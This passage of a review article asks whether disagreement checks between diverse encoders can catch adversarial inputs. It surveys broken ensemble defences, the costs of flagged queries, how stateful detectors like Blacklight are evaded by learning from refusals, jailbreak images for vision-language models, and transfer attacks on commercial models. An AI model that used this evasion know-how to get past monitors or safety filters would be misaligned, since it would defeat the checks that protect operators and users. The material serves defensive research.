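The first version of that re-test had a bug that allowed changes up to ten times larger than the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found it. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate script measures the changes and tests the images on the original defence.

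### The defenders' reply

Defenders can argue that each of these attacks broke a particular design and that a better one might hold. Tramèr and colleagues partly agree. They set out to test the evaluations, and they think some versions of these techniques may well improve robustness. *ATHENA* (2020), which built ensembles from a library of 22 weak defences, concludes that a robust ensemble needs a diverse set of them, and *DVERGE* reports clear gains over earlier ensembles. But *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that none of the individual networks produced by *DVERGE*, *TRS* or Pang and colleagues' method was robust. This was to be expected, because such training mainly makes attacks transfer less between members and does little to stop an attacker who targets all of them.

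There is better evidence that diversity helps at a fixed budget. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) trained three pools of digit classifiers and counted how many separate altered images an attacker needed to fool a given share of each pool. The classifiers in the first pool differed only in their starting weights, those in the second also in their training, and those in the third also in their architecture. The attacker needed the most images for the third pool, especially at a budget of 0.05. To beat a disagreement detector, an attacker must fool the modules with a single image, and needing several means the attack found no single image that fooled that whole share of the pool. A stronger attack might need fewer images, though. Carlini and Wagner also warn that defences often do better on digits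 than on photographs.

Defenders can also point out that some successful attacks needed much larger changes. On digits, Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice at an average change of about 3.8, and feature squeezing forced the attacker up to 4.76. He et al. call 4.76 very small, but it looks like a real gain for the defence. On CIFAR-10 there was no such gain, as the changes stayed invisible. These figures also overstate what an attacker needs, because they record only the best image each search found. On CIFAR-10, He et al. report an average change of 0.95 against colour rounding alone but 0.60 against the full detector. An image that gets past the full detector should normally fool the classifier on the rounded copy too, so the search against colour rounding alone must have missed smaller changes.

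Designers of recent detectors do test them against adaptive attacks. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that compares the outputs of different models. Its AUC fell as the attack put more weight on making the outputs consistent, but was still 0.95 at the highest weight shown. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the designers' own attack, and nearly all of the thirteen defences in 2020 had passed a test of that kind. An attack that puts most of its weight on consistency may also stop fooling the models. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly, checking that the changes stay within the budget, and reporting how often the attack succeeds, so that readers can tell whether a detector did well only because the attack was weak.

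The record of broken defences is good reason to distrust a detector that only its designers have attacked. Testing it against a list of older attacks adds little assurance because, as Tramèr and colleagues note, someone can always build a weak defence that stops any given attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still finds no defence that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed multimodal systems. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes the same history of broken defences for language models.

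These re-tests do not show that disagreement detectors cannot work, because most of the systems tested were not independent modules checking one another. Feature squeezing and the random-dropout detector each ran a single network repeatedly, the three combined detectors all protected one classifier, and the ensembles from 2020 voted instead of raising alarms. The committee of 21 came closest to a set of independent modules, but it consisted of small networks for reading digits. How large encoders with different training data would fare remains an open question.

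Informed attacks may also be getting easier to carry out. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand for a specific defence. *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether AI agents can break published defences on their own. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences written as exercises and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones, and newer models are considerably more capable.

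## The case for redundancy against attackers with limited access

An attacker who has the weights of every module can often find one input that fools them all. Many real attackers don't have the weights, get a limited number of tries and risk being caught each time. Supporters of a middle view accept the evidence from broken defences about fully informed attackers, but argue that diverse modules are still worth running against less informed attackers.

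### Offline and live attempts

Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024), in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, give the example of a detector that catches 99.9% of attacks. Suppose that the detector never changes and the attacker has an exact copy of the whole system. The attacker can then make a large number of unrelated adversarial inputs, run them all through the copy, and send the real system only one that passed. If each input passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n inputs passes is

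1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.001 of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. The operator sees only one input, and it raises no alarm.

Without a copy, the attacker has to make every attempt against the live system. This makes the same detection rate a serious obstacle, although it is almost worthless against an attacker who has a copy. The expected number of alarms before the first success is (1 − p)/p, which is 999 for the same detector. If the operator closes an account after ten alarms, the attacker will need about 100 accounts.

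The detection rate has to hold for the inputs this attacker would send, though. Someone who prepares inputs on similar models and gets half of them past the detector sets off only one alarm on average before succeeding.

### Drawing the detector at random

Fisher and colleagues propose choosing the detector at random for each input, so that attackers no longer benefit from testing offline. An attacker with a complete copy of the system could work out how often an input would pass, but not whether it will pass on a given attempt. This helps only if the family of detectors is large and an input that fools one detector does not fool most of the others.

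They build the family from a single image classifier. A "fingerprint" is the average activation (output value) of a small random set S of d neurons in the classifier's last few layers:

F(x) = (1/d) · Σ A(x, j), summed over the neurons j in S

For each label, such as "toucan", they compare real toucans with pictures of other things that an attack has made the classifier call toucans. They keep a fingerprint if its average value differs enough between the two groups. In their illustration, the gap had to exceed one standard deviation. When a new image arrives and the classifier reports "toucan", the system draws some of the toucan fingerprints and computes

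Σᵢ [ log P_clean(Fᵢ(x)) − log P_attack(Fᵢ(x)) ]

where each P is a bell curve fitted to one of the two groups. A low total raises the alarm. The idea is that an attack mostly changes the neurons that decide the answer, while many others still carry traces of what the picture really shows.

On ImageNet photographs, the detectors caught between 93.6% and 98.7% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, depending on the classifier, the attack and the decision rule. By the formula above, an attacker would set off about 15 alarms before succeeding at the lower detection rate and 76 at the higher one. But the attacks were static and stopped as soon as the classifier was 70% confident in the wrong label, usually after three to ten steps. The tests also used the best 20 of 100,000 sampled fingerprints instead of a fresh draw for each image. They show that good fingerprints are easy to find, but not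 whether random selection stops an attacker who knows about it.

There is reason for doubt, because every fingerprint is taken from the same layers of the same network. An image that makes those layers respond as they would to a real toucan should pass nearly every draw. Carlini and Wagner beat the random-dropout detector in a similar way, by fooling a set of random draws at once. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) found that three defences based on random changes to the image helped against black-box and partly informed attackers but failed against white-box ones, although more randomness forced the white-box attacks to take more steps or make larger changes. They think such defences may be safe to use where attackers must work in real time or keep their changes small.

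### What an alarm costs

Researchers usually measure black-box attacks by the number of queries they need. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that queries differ greatly in cost. A social media site will accept a thousand holiday photographs without complaint, but may suspend an account after a few prohibited images. They propose the measure

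cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total counts all queries, Q_flagged counts those the filter identifies as prohibited, and c₀ and c_flagged are the costs of each. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. In the existing attacks they tested, at least half of the queries were flagged.

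Attackers can adapt to this too. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to approach the filter's boundary from the permitted side, so they used fewer flagged queries and more unflagged ones. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the original version of one attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged. The new version needed 311, with 79 flagged. If a site allowed seven violations per account, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. At that point the images were noticeably altered but still recognisable as prohibited content.

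Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, estimate that someone running an ordinary attack on X would lose their account after about 20 posts, assuming a limit of ten violations. They also point out that avoiding flagged queries can use up more accounts than it saves. One earlier stealthy attack made about a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. At X's limit of 2,400 posts a day, the ordinary queries would use up about 400 accounts and the flagged ones only ten. Their own attacks balance the burdens of the two kinds of query and in some settings reduce the total burden by up to 40%. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender.

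All these figures are for a single filter. A disagreement detector should make the search harder, because intermediate images will often fool some modules before others and trigger the detector. The effect would be smaller for an attacker who starts from an input that already fools most of the modules.

Penalties also fall on honest users. At a false positive rate of 1%, someone who uploads 1,000 ordinary photographs will trigger ten alarms on average, enough to lose the account under the rule above. Combining detectors can make this much worse. Wen (2024), in *HOLMES*, argues that detection is valuable because it lets a service identify attackers and refuse their requests. Wen's system runs three detectors on a classifier's output scores. When any one detector could raise the alarm, the system caught 99.9% of targeted static attacks on ImageNet but also flagged 26.6% of clean images, so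 an honest user would reach ten alarms after about 38 photographs. Requiring all three to agree cut false positives to 2.4% and detection to 94.8%.

### Watching for suspicious sequences

A black-box attacker who searches for an adversarial input by querying the system has to send many slightly different versions of the same image. An operator can look for sequences of similar queries even if no single query is suspicious. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known system of this kind.

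Blacklight rounds the colour values of each image coarsely, so that tiny changes mostly disappear. It then slides a window along the values, 20 or 50 at a time, and turns the contents of each window into a hash, a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint (unrelated to the neural fingerprints above) and flags the image if more than 25 of them match those of any earlier query. The comparison covers all accounts, so opening new ones doesn't help an attacker. The operator only has to keep secret a random number mixed into the hashes, which is easy to replace if it leaks, as Carlini and colleagues require.

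Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image tasks. It usually detected an attack within two to seven queries, although one slower attack took 19 to 48. When Blacklight refused every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Attackers could wait for its database to reset after each refusal, but with daily resets the fastest attack would have taken about three years.

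Three years later, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, broke Blacklight and three similar systems. An attacker learns from each refusal that a query was too close to an earlier one. Their attacks use the first refusals to estimate how different the queries have to be, then keep later queries just different enough to be accepted. For every combination of defence and dataset, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. One attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier needed about 1,500 queries with Blacklight in place and 900 without it. At commercial prices, the extra queries cost from less than $1 to about $18.

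When Feng and colleagues ran Blacklight together with another of these defences, one attack still succeeded 95% of the time because it treated the pair as a single black box and learned from their combined refusals. Making Blacklight stricter raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

In most of these tests, an attacker whose query was refused lost only that query. One of the four systems closed the attacker's account instead, and standard attacks needed between 2 and 21 accounts to get past it. Buying those accounts is a real expense, but a small one for anyone who can buy them in bulk.

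Newer systems are designed to reveal less to attackers. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) records the relations between queries in a graph, and reports better results than earlier systems against both ordinary and adaptive attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds hidden randomness to the rounding step, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn how different queries must be to avoid detection. The system then checks whether the classifier's confidence drifts over a run of similar images, as it does when an attacker chooses each query based on the last answer. Feng and colleagues' attack failed against this system because queries different enough to avoid detection no longer led to a successful adversarial input.

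The second check also addresses a weakness of Blacklight, which flags similar frames from a fixed camera as an attack. On a mixture of ImageNet photographs, camera stills and attacks, Lee and colleagues measured an average false positive rate of 42% for Blacklight and 6% for their own system. The mixture contained unusually many camera stills, but even 6% would be far too high for a service where attacks are rare. Their system also needs at least 15 similar queries to classify a sequence, so it can't catch an attacker who succeeds on the first few.

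### Whether secrecy lasts

Critics object that limited access is often temporary. An employee may leak the weights, an intruder may copy them from a server, or the operator may have built the system from encoders that anyone can download. Li, Shan and colleagues assume an attacker with no access to the weights, so their results don't cover any of these cases.

Keeping the choice of encoders secret adds less protection than it seems to. If a defender picks five encoders from 20 public ones, an input that fools all 20 into giving the same wrong answer will get past any of the 15,504 possible sets.

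Attackers can also craft inputs on substitute models, so a system like Blacklight has no sequence of queries to detect. Debenedetti and colleagues note that this approach produces no flagged queries until the attacker sends the finished input. They considered its success rates limited in 2023, but Nie and colleagues have since misled commercial models most of the time without querying them.

Defenders can reply that a substitute only approximates the target, so the attacker can't be sure offline that an input will pass the live detector, and each failure may raise an alarm. To train a more faithful substitute on the target's own answers, the attacker needs examples of what the filter blocks, and Debenedetti and colleagues point out that collecting them means sending queries that get flagged. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023)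 reports that researchers have also proposed defending against model stealing by checking query history, since some methods of copying a model send very similar queries.

This reply is strongest when the defender can change the secret faster than attackers can learn it. Blacklight's random number can easily be changed every day, but a set of encoders can't be replaced as easily, and new encoders may share the old ones' weaknesses. How well attacks transfer from substitute models to the defender's encoders therefore matters more than whether the weights are secret.

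### Which deployments fit

The middle view applies best to services that run on the operator's own servers, where every attempt leaves a record. It is much weaker for products that attackers can buy. Someone who owns the same model of car or phone can test inputs in private, without extracting the weights, and use only those that work. Unless the device reports its alarms to the manufacturer, the manufacturer won't learn of these attempts.

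Even on a server, alarms deter attackers only if the operator can link attempts to a person or an account that is expensive to replace, and acts before the attacker succeeds. Services that are anonymous or offer free accounts lose much of this advantage. So do services where the modules disagree on so many clean inputs that the operator has to ignore most alarms.

The number of successes the attacker needs also matters. A spammer who has to get thousands of images past a filter will keep losing accounts to detection, unless one successful image can be reused. Someone trying to get a single piece of malware into a company needs to succeed only once, and may be willing to lose a hundred accounts in the process.

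## Do different encoders fail on the same inputs?

A second encoder is useful only if it is right on some of the attacked inputs where the first is wrong. How often that happens depends on what the encoders were trained on, how strong the attack is, and whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.

### How correlation weakens a second opinion

Suppose two modules judge the same attacked input, and a module misses the attack if it gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. If they miss with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

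P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* applies this formula to safeguards around language models, but it holds for any two yes-or-no events. When each module misses 10% of attacks, the pair misses 1% if ρ is 0, and 1% + 0.5 · 9% = 5.5% if ρ is 0.5. The second module then catches 45% of the attacks that get past the first, compared with 90% if their misses were independent.

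A value of ρ means little without the miss rates. If one module misses 50% of attacks and the other misses 10%, at most 10% of attacks can fool both, so ρ cannot exceed 0.33. At that value, every attack that fools the better module also fools the worse one, so the worse module adds nothing.

In the earlier calculation, five checkers that each miss 10% of attacks all miss the same attack only once in 100,000, but even a low correlation between pairs can make that rate much higher. Suppose 20% of attacks are especially strong, and each checker independently misses 40% of those and 2.5% of the rest. Each checker still misses 10% overall, and ρ for any two of them is only 0.25, but all five miss about one attack in 490.

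The formula simplifies for attacks designed to fool one particular module. Such an attack fools that module nearly every time, so p₁ is close to 1, the square root is close to 0, and the joint miss rate is roughly p₂, the rate at which the attack transfers to the other module. A two-module detector would therefore miss attacks on one of its modules at about the transfer rate, provided that the transfer rate counts only cases where both modules give the same wrong answer.

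### What counts as failing together

The formula describes same-input failure, where two modules both miss a single altered image. Researchers sometimes measure same-task failure instead, where the attacker can make a separate altered copy of the same photograph to fool each module. According to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, an earlier version of that paper confused the two.

For example, an attacker might be able to alter 90 of 100 photographs to fool encoder A, and separately alter the same 90 to fool encoder B. The same-task failure rate is then 90%. If no copy altered to fool one encoder also fools the other, the transfer rate is 0%, and a detector that flags disagreement between the encoders would catch every copy. Neither rate gives the failure rate of the combined detector, because an attacker who targets both encoders together might still find one altered copy of each photograph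 that fools both.

Defenses that fail on the same tasks can seem to share a weakness when those tasks are simply easier to attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* controls for this with two independent runs of the same attack on an unprotected language model. The runs succeeded on much the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, by at most 0.026, too little to distinguish from chance. The equivalent control for encoders would be to attack one encoder twice and see which photographs it gets wrong both times. In the same paper, combining the safeguards' separate results underestimated how often attacks got past the whole stack in every comparison precise enough to tell.

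### Why an attack on one encoder fools another

Models with the same architecture process pixels similarly, so they may respond to similar small changes. Models trained on the same data tend to learn the same predictive features, including faint patterns that correlate with a label in the training images but mean nothing to a person. An attack that alters such a pattern can fool every model that relies on it, whatever the model's architecture. Developers also often fine-tune the same downloadable pretrained weights, which spreads these features to more models.

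Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated these causes. They trained 60 classifiers to label faces as real or manipulated, using every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They then altered 2,000 manipulated images to fool each classifier, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and tested the altered images on the other 59. They used two attacks, a version of AutoAttack and one that looked for changes that still worked after slight rotations, shifts and added noise. The table shows how many percentage points transfer rose when two classifiers shared a characteristic, with their other characteristics held fixed.

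| What the two classifiers share | AutoAttack | Attack that tolerates shifts and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type of architecture only | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Mamede and colleagues suggest that sharing an architecture makes classifiers sensitive to similar small changes, that they learn the same cues from shared data, and that the two attacks exploit these similarities to different degrees. They did not test this directly. But judging by the figures, a defender who picks five architectures with the same pretraining probably gets much less diversity than one would expect from five architectures.

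Older studies of mistakes on non-adversarial images also suggest that training data affects which errors classifiers share. They measure error consistency, which *LAION-C* (2025) describes as two classifiers' agreement beyond chance on which images they get right, as a fraction of the maximum possible. For classifiers with equal error rates, this equals ρ. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found high error consistency among convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers, despite large differences in design. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), retraining one network on a very different version of the images reduced shared errors more than switching to another convolutional architecture. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports that classifiers built from image generators made mistakes more like people's than like those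 of ordinary classifiers. These results suggest where to look for diverse modules, but they don't show how those modules would perform under attack.

Average transfer rates can make a target look safer than it is. In the deepfake study, an average of 7.2% of AutoAttack's images and 19.5% of the other attack's fooled a second classifier. But for 64.5% of images, at least one of the many altered copies fooled the target. None of these copies was made using a classifier that had the target's architecture or was trained on its full set of manipulated images. An attacker who gets no feedback from the target would succeed at most this often, because they would not know which copy to send.

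Those classifiers have only two labels, so any two that an attack fools will always agree. With more possible answers, fooled models can give different wrong answers, which a disagreement detector can catch. *MissClick* (2026) tests attacks on two models that decide where to click on a screen, UGround and OS-Atlas. One attack on UGround also misled OS-Atlas 54.7% of the time, but only 14.2% of attacks transferred in the opposite direction. When the attacker wanted a particular error, no attack transferred more than 8.7% of the time.

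The choice of attack can matter as much as the choice of models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran many attacks under the same conditions, with a convolutional network as the source and perturbations limited to 16/255. A basic multi-step attack fooled the source 99.6% of the time but fooled a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, only 7.5% of the time. A more elaborate attack fooled the transformer 46.3% of the time. Low transfer is therefore weak evidence that models are diverse unless the attack was strong.

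Hardening every encoder against attack may also make their weaknesses more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. The models differ only in their visual encoders. Attacks made on an ordinary encoder transferred weakly to hardened ones, but attacks made on one hardened encoder transferred better to the others. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested 36 image classifiers and likewise found that attacks made on adversarially trained models transferred better than attacks made on standard models. A defender might do better to combine hardened and ordinary encoders, although the ordinary ones would be easier to fool directly.

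### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

The best-known negative result comes from Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), who tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models with various visual encoders and language models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. An image jailbreak is a single image that gets a model to comply with many different harmful requests. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for, usually within 500 steps. But images made on any of 30 individual models had little or no effect on the others, even those with the same visual encoder or language model. Images made on groups of eight models also failed outside the group.

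Image jailbreaks transferred only between nearly identical models. In one test, the models started from the same weights and differed only in some extra training data. An image made on one model raised the harmfulness score of the others' answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model. Transfer weakened when a model had more training. An image made on eight very similar models worked almost as well on another similar model, unless that model had gone through an extra stage of training.

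The same experiments are less encouraging about joint attacks, because jailbreaking eight models with one image took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. The models shared almost no failures when Schaeffer and colleagues attacked them separately, but all failed together when the attack targeted the whole group. Each colour value in the image could take any of its 256 possible levels, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could do with only small changes to the image. Schaeffer and colleagues also stress that they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they do not rule out transferable image jailbreaks.

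### Attacks on inputs and on representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose that attacks on the input can transfer between models because models trained on similar data compute similar functions of their input. In their account, an attack on one model's internal representation usually has no particular effect on another's, because each model represents the information in its own way.

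They proved this for a simple case. Model A computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) represents the input x as H numbers and w is a list of weights. Model B gives exactly the same outputs using a rotated representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), and correspondingly rotated weights, Qᵀw. Any change to x has the same effect on both models. If the attacker instead adds δ to the representation, the outputs change by

A: w · δ
B: w · Qδ

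When Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging change to A, the effect on B averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√H times the effect on A. For a representation with H = 4,096 numbers, the effect on B would typically be less than 2% of the effect on A, and equally likely to push in the right or wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues then tested the idea on real models. They trained ten identical image classifiers from different random starting weights and looked for a single change that would make images of one class look like another. Pixel changes transferred to the other classifiers with similar or slightly lower success. Changes to internal layers worked on the attacked classifier but mostly failed on the others, with occasional exceptions at the earliest layer. The allowed changes were much larger than 8/255, so the pixel results are weak evidence about small changes.

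One study compared text attacks on language models with attacks on the vectors that a model receives in place of words. The vector attacks did not transfer between independently developed models, but often did between versions of a single model fine-tuned on different data. The representations of these versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for the independent models.

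By this account, image jailbreaks may not transfer even though an image is an input, because a change to the image reaches the language model as a change to its internal representation. In the vision-language models tested, a small adapter network converts the encoder's output into vectors for the language model, and these adapters differ from model to model. In 16 of these models, Gupta and colleagues found text attacks that transferred to some of the others up to 100% of the time. Attacks on the adapter's output also transferred when the researchers optimised them against the language model alone.

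If this explanation is right, the adapters blocked the 2024 jailbreaks, and their failure is little evidence of whether the encoders have different weaknesses. The theory is only a rough guide, since real models differ by more than a rotation. The experiments also did not cover models that process images and text together from the start.

### Transfer to commercial models

Three attacks from 2026 aimed to make a commercial model misdescribe a picture, which is an easier goal than a jailbreak. Each used a group of encoders from the CLIP family, which learn to match images with captions, to work out how to alter the picture, then sent the altered picture to the commercial model. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) counted any wrong description as a success. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026)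 required the model to describe a different picture that the attacker had chosen. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reported results for both criteria.

| Test | Commercial model | Budget | Any wrong description | Chosen description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 8/255 on average | 80.0% | not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 8/255 on average | 81.7% | not reported |
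| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8/255 on average | 66.8% | not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 8/255 | 61% | 20% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 16/255 | 97% | 79% |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 | 16/255 | 67% | 26% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 16/255 | not reported | 60% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | 16/255 | not reported | 61% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16/255 | not reported | 97% |

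The chosen descriptions matter most for a disagreement detector, because they mean the encoders and the commercial model make the same mistake. A defender who used GPT-6 Astra to check a classifier built on the attacked encoders would have missed roughly 60% of these attacks.

These figures support only limited conclusions. Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each used only 100 examples for their main tests on commercial models, and another language model judged whether the attacks had succeeded. A stricter test, which required the description to contain every keyword of the chosen picture, gave lower success rates of 20% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. With a budget of 4/255, every attack that Zhao and colleagues tried was weak on the two GPT-6 models. Results for one model also may not carry over to the next. The attack that got its chosen description from GPT-4o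 79% of the time did so only 2% of the time on GPT-6 Astra.

Attacks succeeded much more often when they targeted several encoders at once. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, an older attack that used one encoder at a time succeeded at most 3% of the time. Their own attack used a group of encoders, and adding two models from outside the CLIP family to that group raised its success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73%. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o. Attacks made on either of two models alone succeeded 13% or 16% of the time, and an attack on both together succeeded 41% of the time. Adding two more models raised this only to 45%. An attacker may therefore get most of the available transfer from a few well-chosen models.

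Some differences between encoders remain. In a preliminary test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, one attack succeeded 82% of the time against a CLIP encoder but only 39% to 52% of the time against three other large encoders. *VEAttack* (2025) found that attacks made on the specially adapted encoders of two vision-language models transferred poorly to other models. The encoders' representations formed separate clusters, which may explain why attackers prefer general-purpose encoders such as CLIP.

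Encoders can share weaknesses even when they rely on different parts of a picture. Zhang and colleagues compared the 20% of image patches that mattered most to a SigLIP encoder with those that mattered most to each of two CLIP encoders. The overlap (patches in both sets divided by patches in either) was 0.16 and 0.10, close to the roughly 0.11 expected from two random selections. Their attack concentrated its changes on the parts a caption would mention, such as the dog in a photograph of a dog. Any encoder that describes the picture correctly probably needs those parts, so choosing a different encoder may not remove this weakness.

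### Are encoders becoming more alike?

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) proposes that models represent the world in more similar ways as they improve. If their weaknesses also converge, disagreement detectors will become less useful over time.

Researchers disagree about how much models' representations converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares vision models with language models and finds little evidence, after statistical calibration, that the overall structure of their representations converges as the models get larger. But if one model places two items close together, another tends to do the same. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that models also converge on larger patterns of which items are related, but much less on the exact distances between them.

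None of this shows whether encoders fail on the same inputs. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) points out that such comparisons don't directly test whether image changes that leave one model's predictions unchanged also leave another's unchanged. Some of the independent language models that Gupta and colleagues studied scored as high as 0.99 on one common similarity measure, even though attacks on representations mostly failed to transfer between such models.

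There is little direct evidence about vision models. The error-consistency studies show that many classifiers share mistakes, but not whether pairs of encoders share more of them as they improve. The commercial tests give only indirect evidence. Zhao and colleagues report that an earlier attack made on CLIP encoders succeeded more than 90% of the time on models like GPT-4o, but only 40% of the time on GPT-6 Astra. If newer encoders were becoming more like CLIP, one would expect the success rate to rise, not fall. But OpenAI may have added other protections, and new encoders could be growing more like each other while becoming less like CLIP.

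### What would settle the question

The deepfake study's design could work for large encoders. Researchers would need encoders of several sizes, trained on data that overlaps fully, partly or not at all. They would attack each encoder with the strongest available methods, test every altered image on all the others, and count how often two encoders gave the same wrong answer. They would need to set the alarm thresholds to give a fixed rate of false alarms on clean images. Attacking each encoder a second time would show how many of the shared errors came from photographs that are easy to attack.

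They would then need to attack the encoders jointly, to test the defenders' prediction that this takes a larger budget than fooling one. A clearly larger budget, even for the largest encoders, would be strong evidence for the defenders' view. If transfer were low but the joint attack needed no extra budget, diversity would help only against attackers who cannot compute gradients for every encoder or for close substitutes.

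## Does a check between encoders survive an attack on all of them?

An attacker may be able to find one change to the input that fools every encoder. A check between encoders is still useful if that change must be much larger than one that fools a single encoder, or if the attacker cannot make the wrong outputs agree. Few experiments have measured either, so it helps to first calculate how much larger the change must be in a simple case.

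### The attacker's extra cost in a toy case

This illustrative calculation does not describe any real system. Suppose k linear modules each choose between two labels. Because module i is linear, its gradient gᵢ is the same for every input, and we scale it to length 1. All the modules have the same margin m, and a change δ to the input fools module i when gᵢ · δ ≥ m, so the smallest change that fools one module has length m. Every pair of gradients also has the same cosine c, which is 0 if their directions are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

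If δ fools every module, the average of the products gᵢ · δ must be at least m. That average equals ḡ · δ, where ḡ is the average gradient, and it cannot exceed the length of ḡ times the length of δ. So δ must be at least m/‖ḡ‖ long. Since ‖ḡ‖² works out to (1 + (k − 1)c)/k, the smallest change that fools every module has length

m · √[ k / (1 + (k − 1)c) ]

The attacker achieves this minimum by pushing along ḡ, which makes equal progress on every module.

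At c = 0, an attacker needs a change of size 2.24m to fool five modules and 4.47m to fool twenty. At c = 0.25, the attacker needs 1.58m for five and 1.87m for twenty, and never more than 2m however many modules are added. The required change levels off at m/√c. The defenders' prediction that each added module forces a larger change is therefore right in this case, but if the gradients have anything in common, most of the gain comes from the first few modules.

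The toy case also shows why poor transfer is weak evidence that a check will survive an attack on both modules. At c = 0.25, a change aimed only at the first module must be 4m long to fool the second as well, while a change aimed at both needs to be only 1.26m long. Even at c = 0.9, the smallest change that fools one module fails on the other, but a change that fools both needs to be only 3% longer.

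Real modules are nonlinear, their margins differ, and most tests limit the largest change to any colour value instead of the overall length of the change. The last difference matters least, because the factor is about the same if the gradients' entries look like random numbers. Curved decision boundaries could either reduce or increase the change needed for a joint attack.

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, derived a closely related result for a network that performs M tasks at once. They showed that the most a tiny change can raise the average loss is proportional to

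√[ (1 + (M − 1)c) / M ]

when all the tasks' gradients are equally correlated. This is the reciprocal of the factor above, with tasks in place of modules. They concluded that attacking several tasks is harder than attacking one unless the tasks are perfectly correlated. In their tests on indoor scenes, the combined gradient generally shrank as they added tasks, with depth estimation the exception.

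The measured benefit was much smaller than the formula might suggest. On street scenes, a network trained only to label every pixel scored 44.8 on clean images and 15.8 under attack. When the attack targeted every task, a network that also estimated depth scored 16.0, and one that estimated depth and reconstructed the image scored 16.4. The tasks shared one encoder, so these networks were less diverse than a set of separate encoders would be. The theorem also covers only the first tiny step of an attack, and a real attack takes many steps.

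### Comparing a detector with a segmenter

In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit test a check between two kinds of vision model for self-driving cars. An object detector draws a labelled box around each object, and an instance segmentation model traces each object's outline and labels it. The two outputs match on an object if they give it the same label and their boxes overlap enough, for example by 50%. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the share of the detector's objects that have a match and the share of the segmenter's, which simplifies to

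C = 2 · (number of matches) / (N_det + N_seg)

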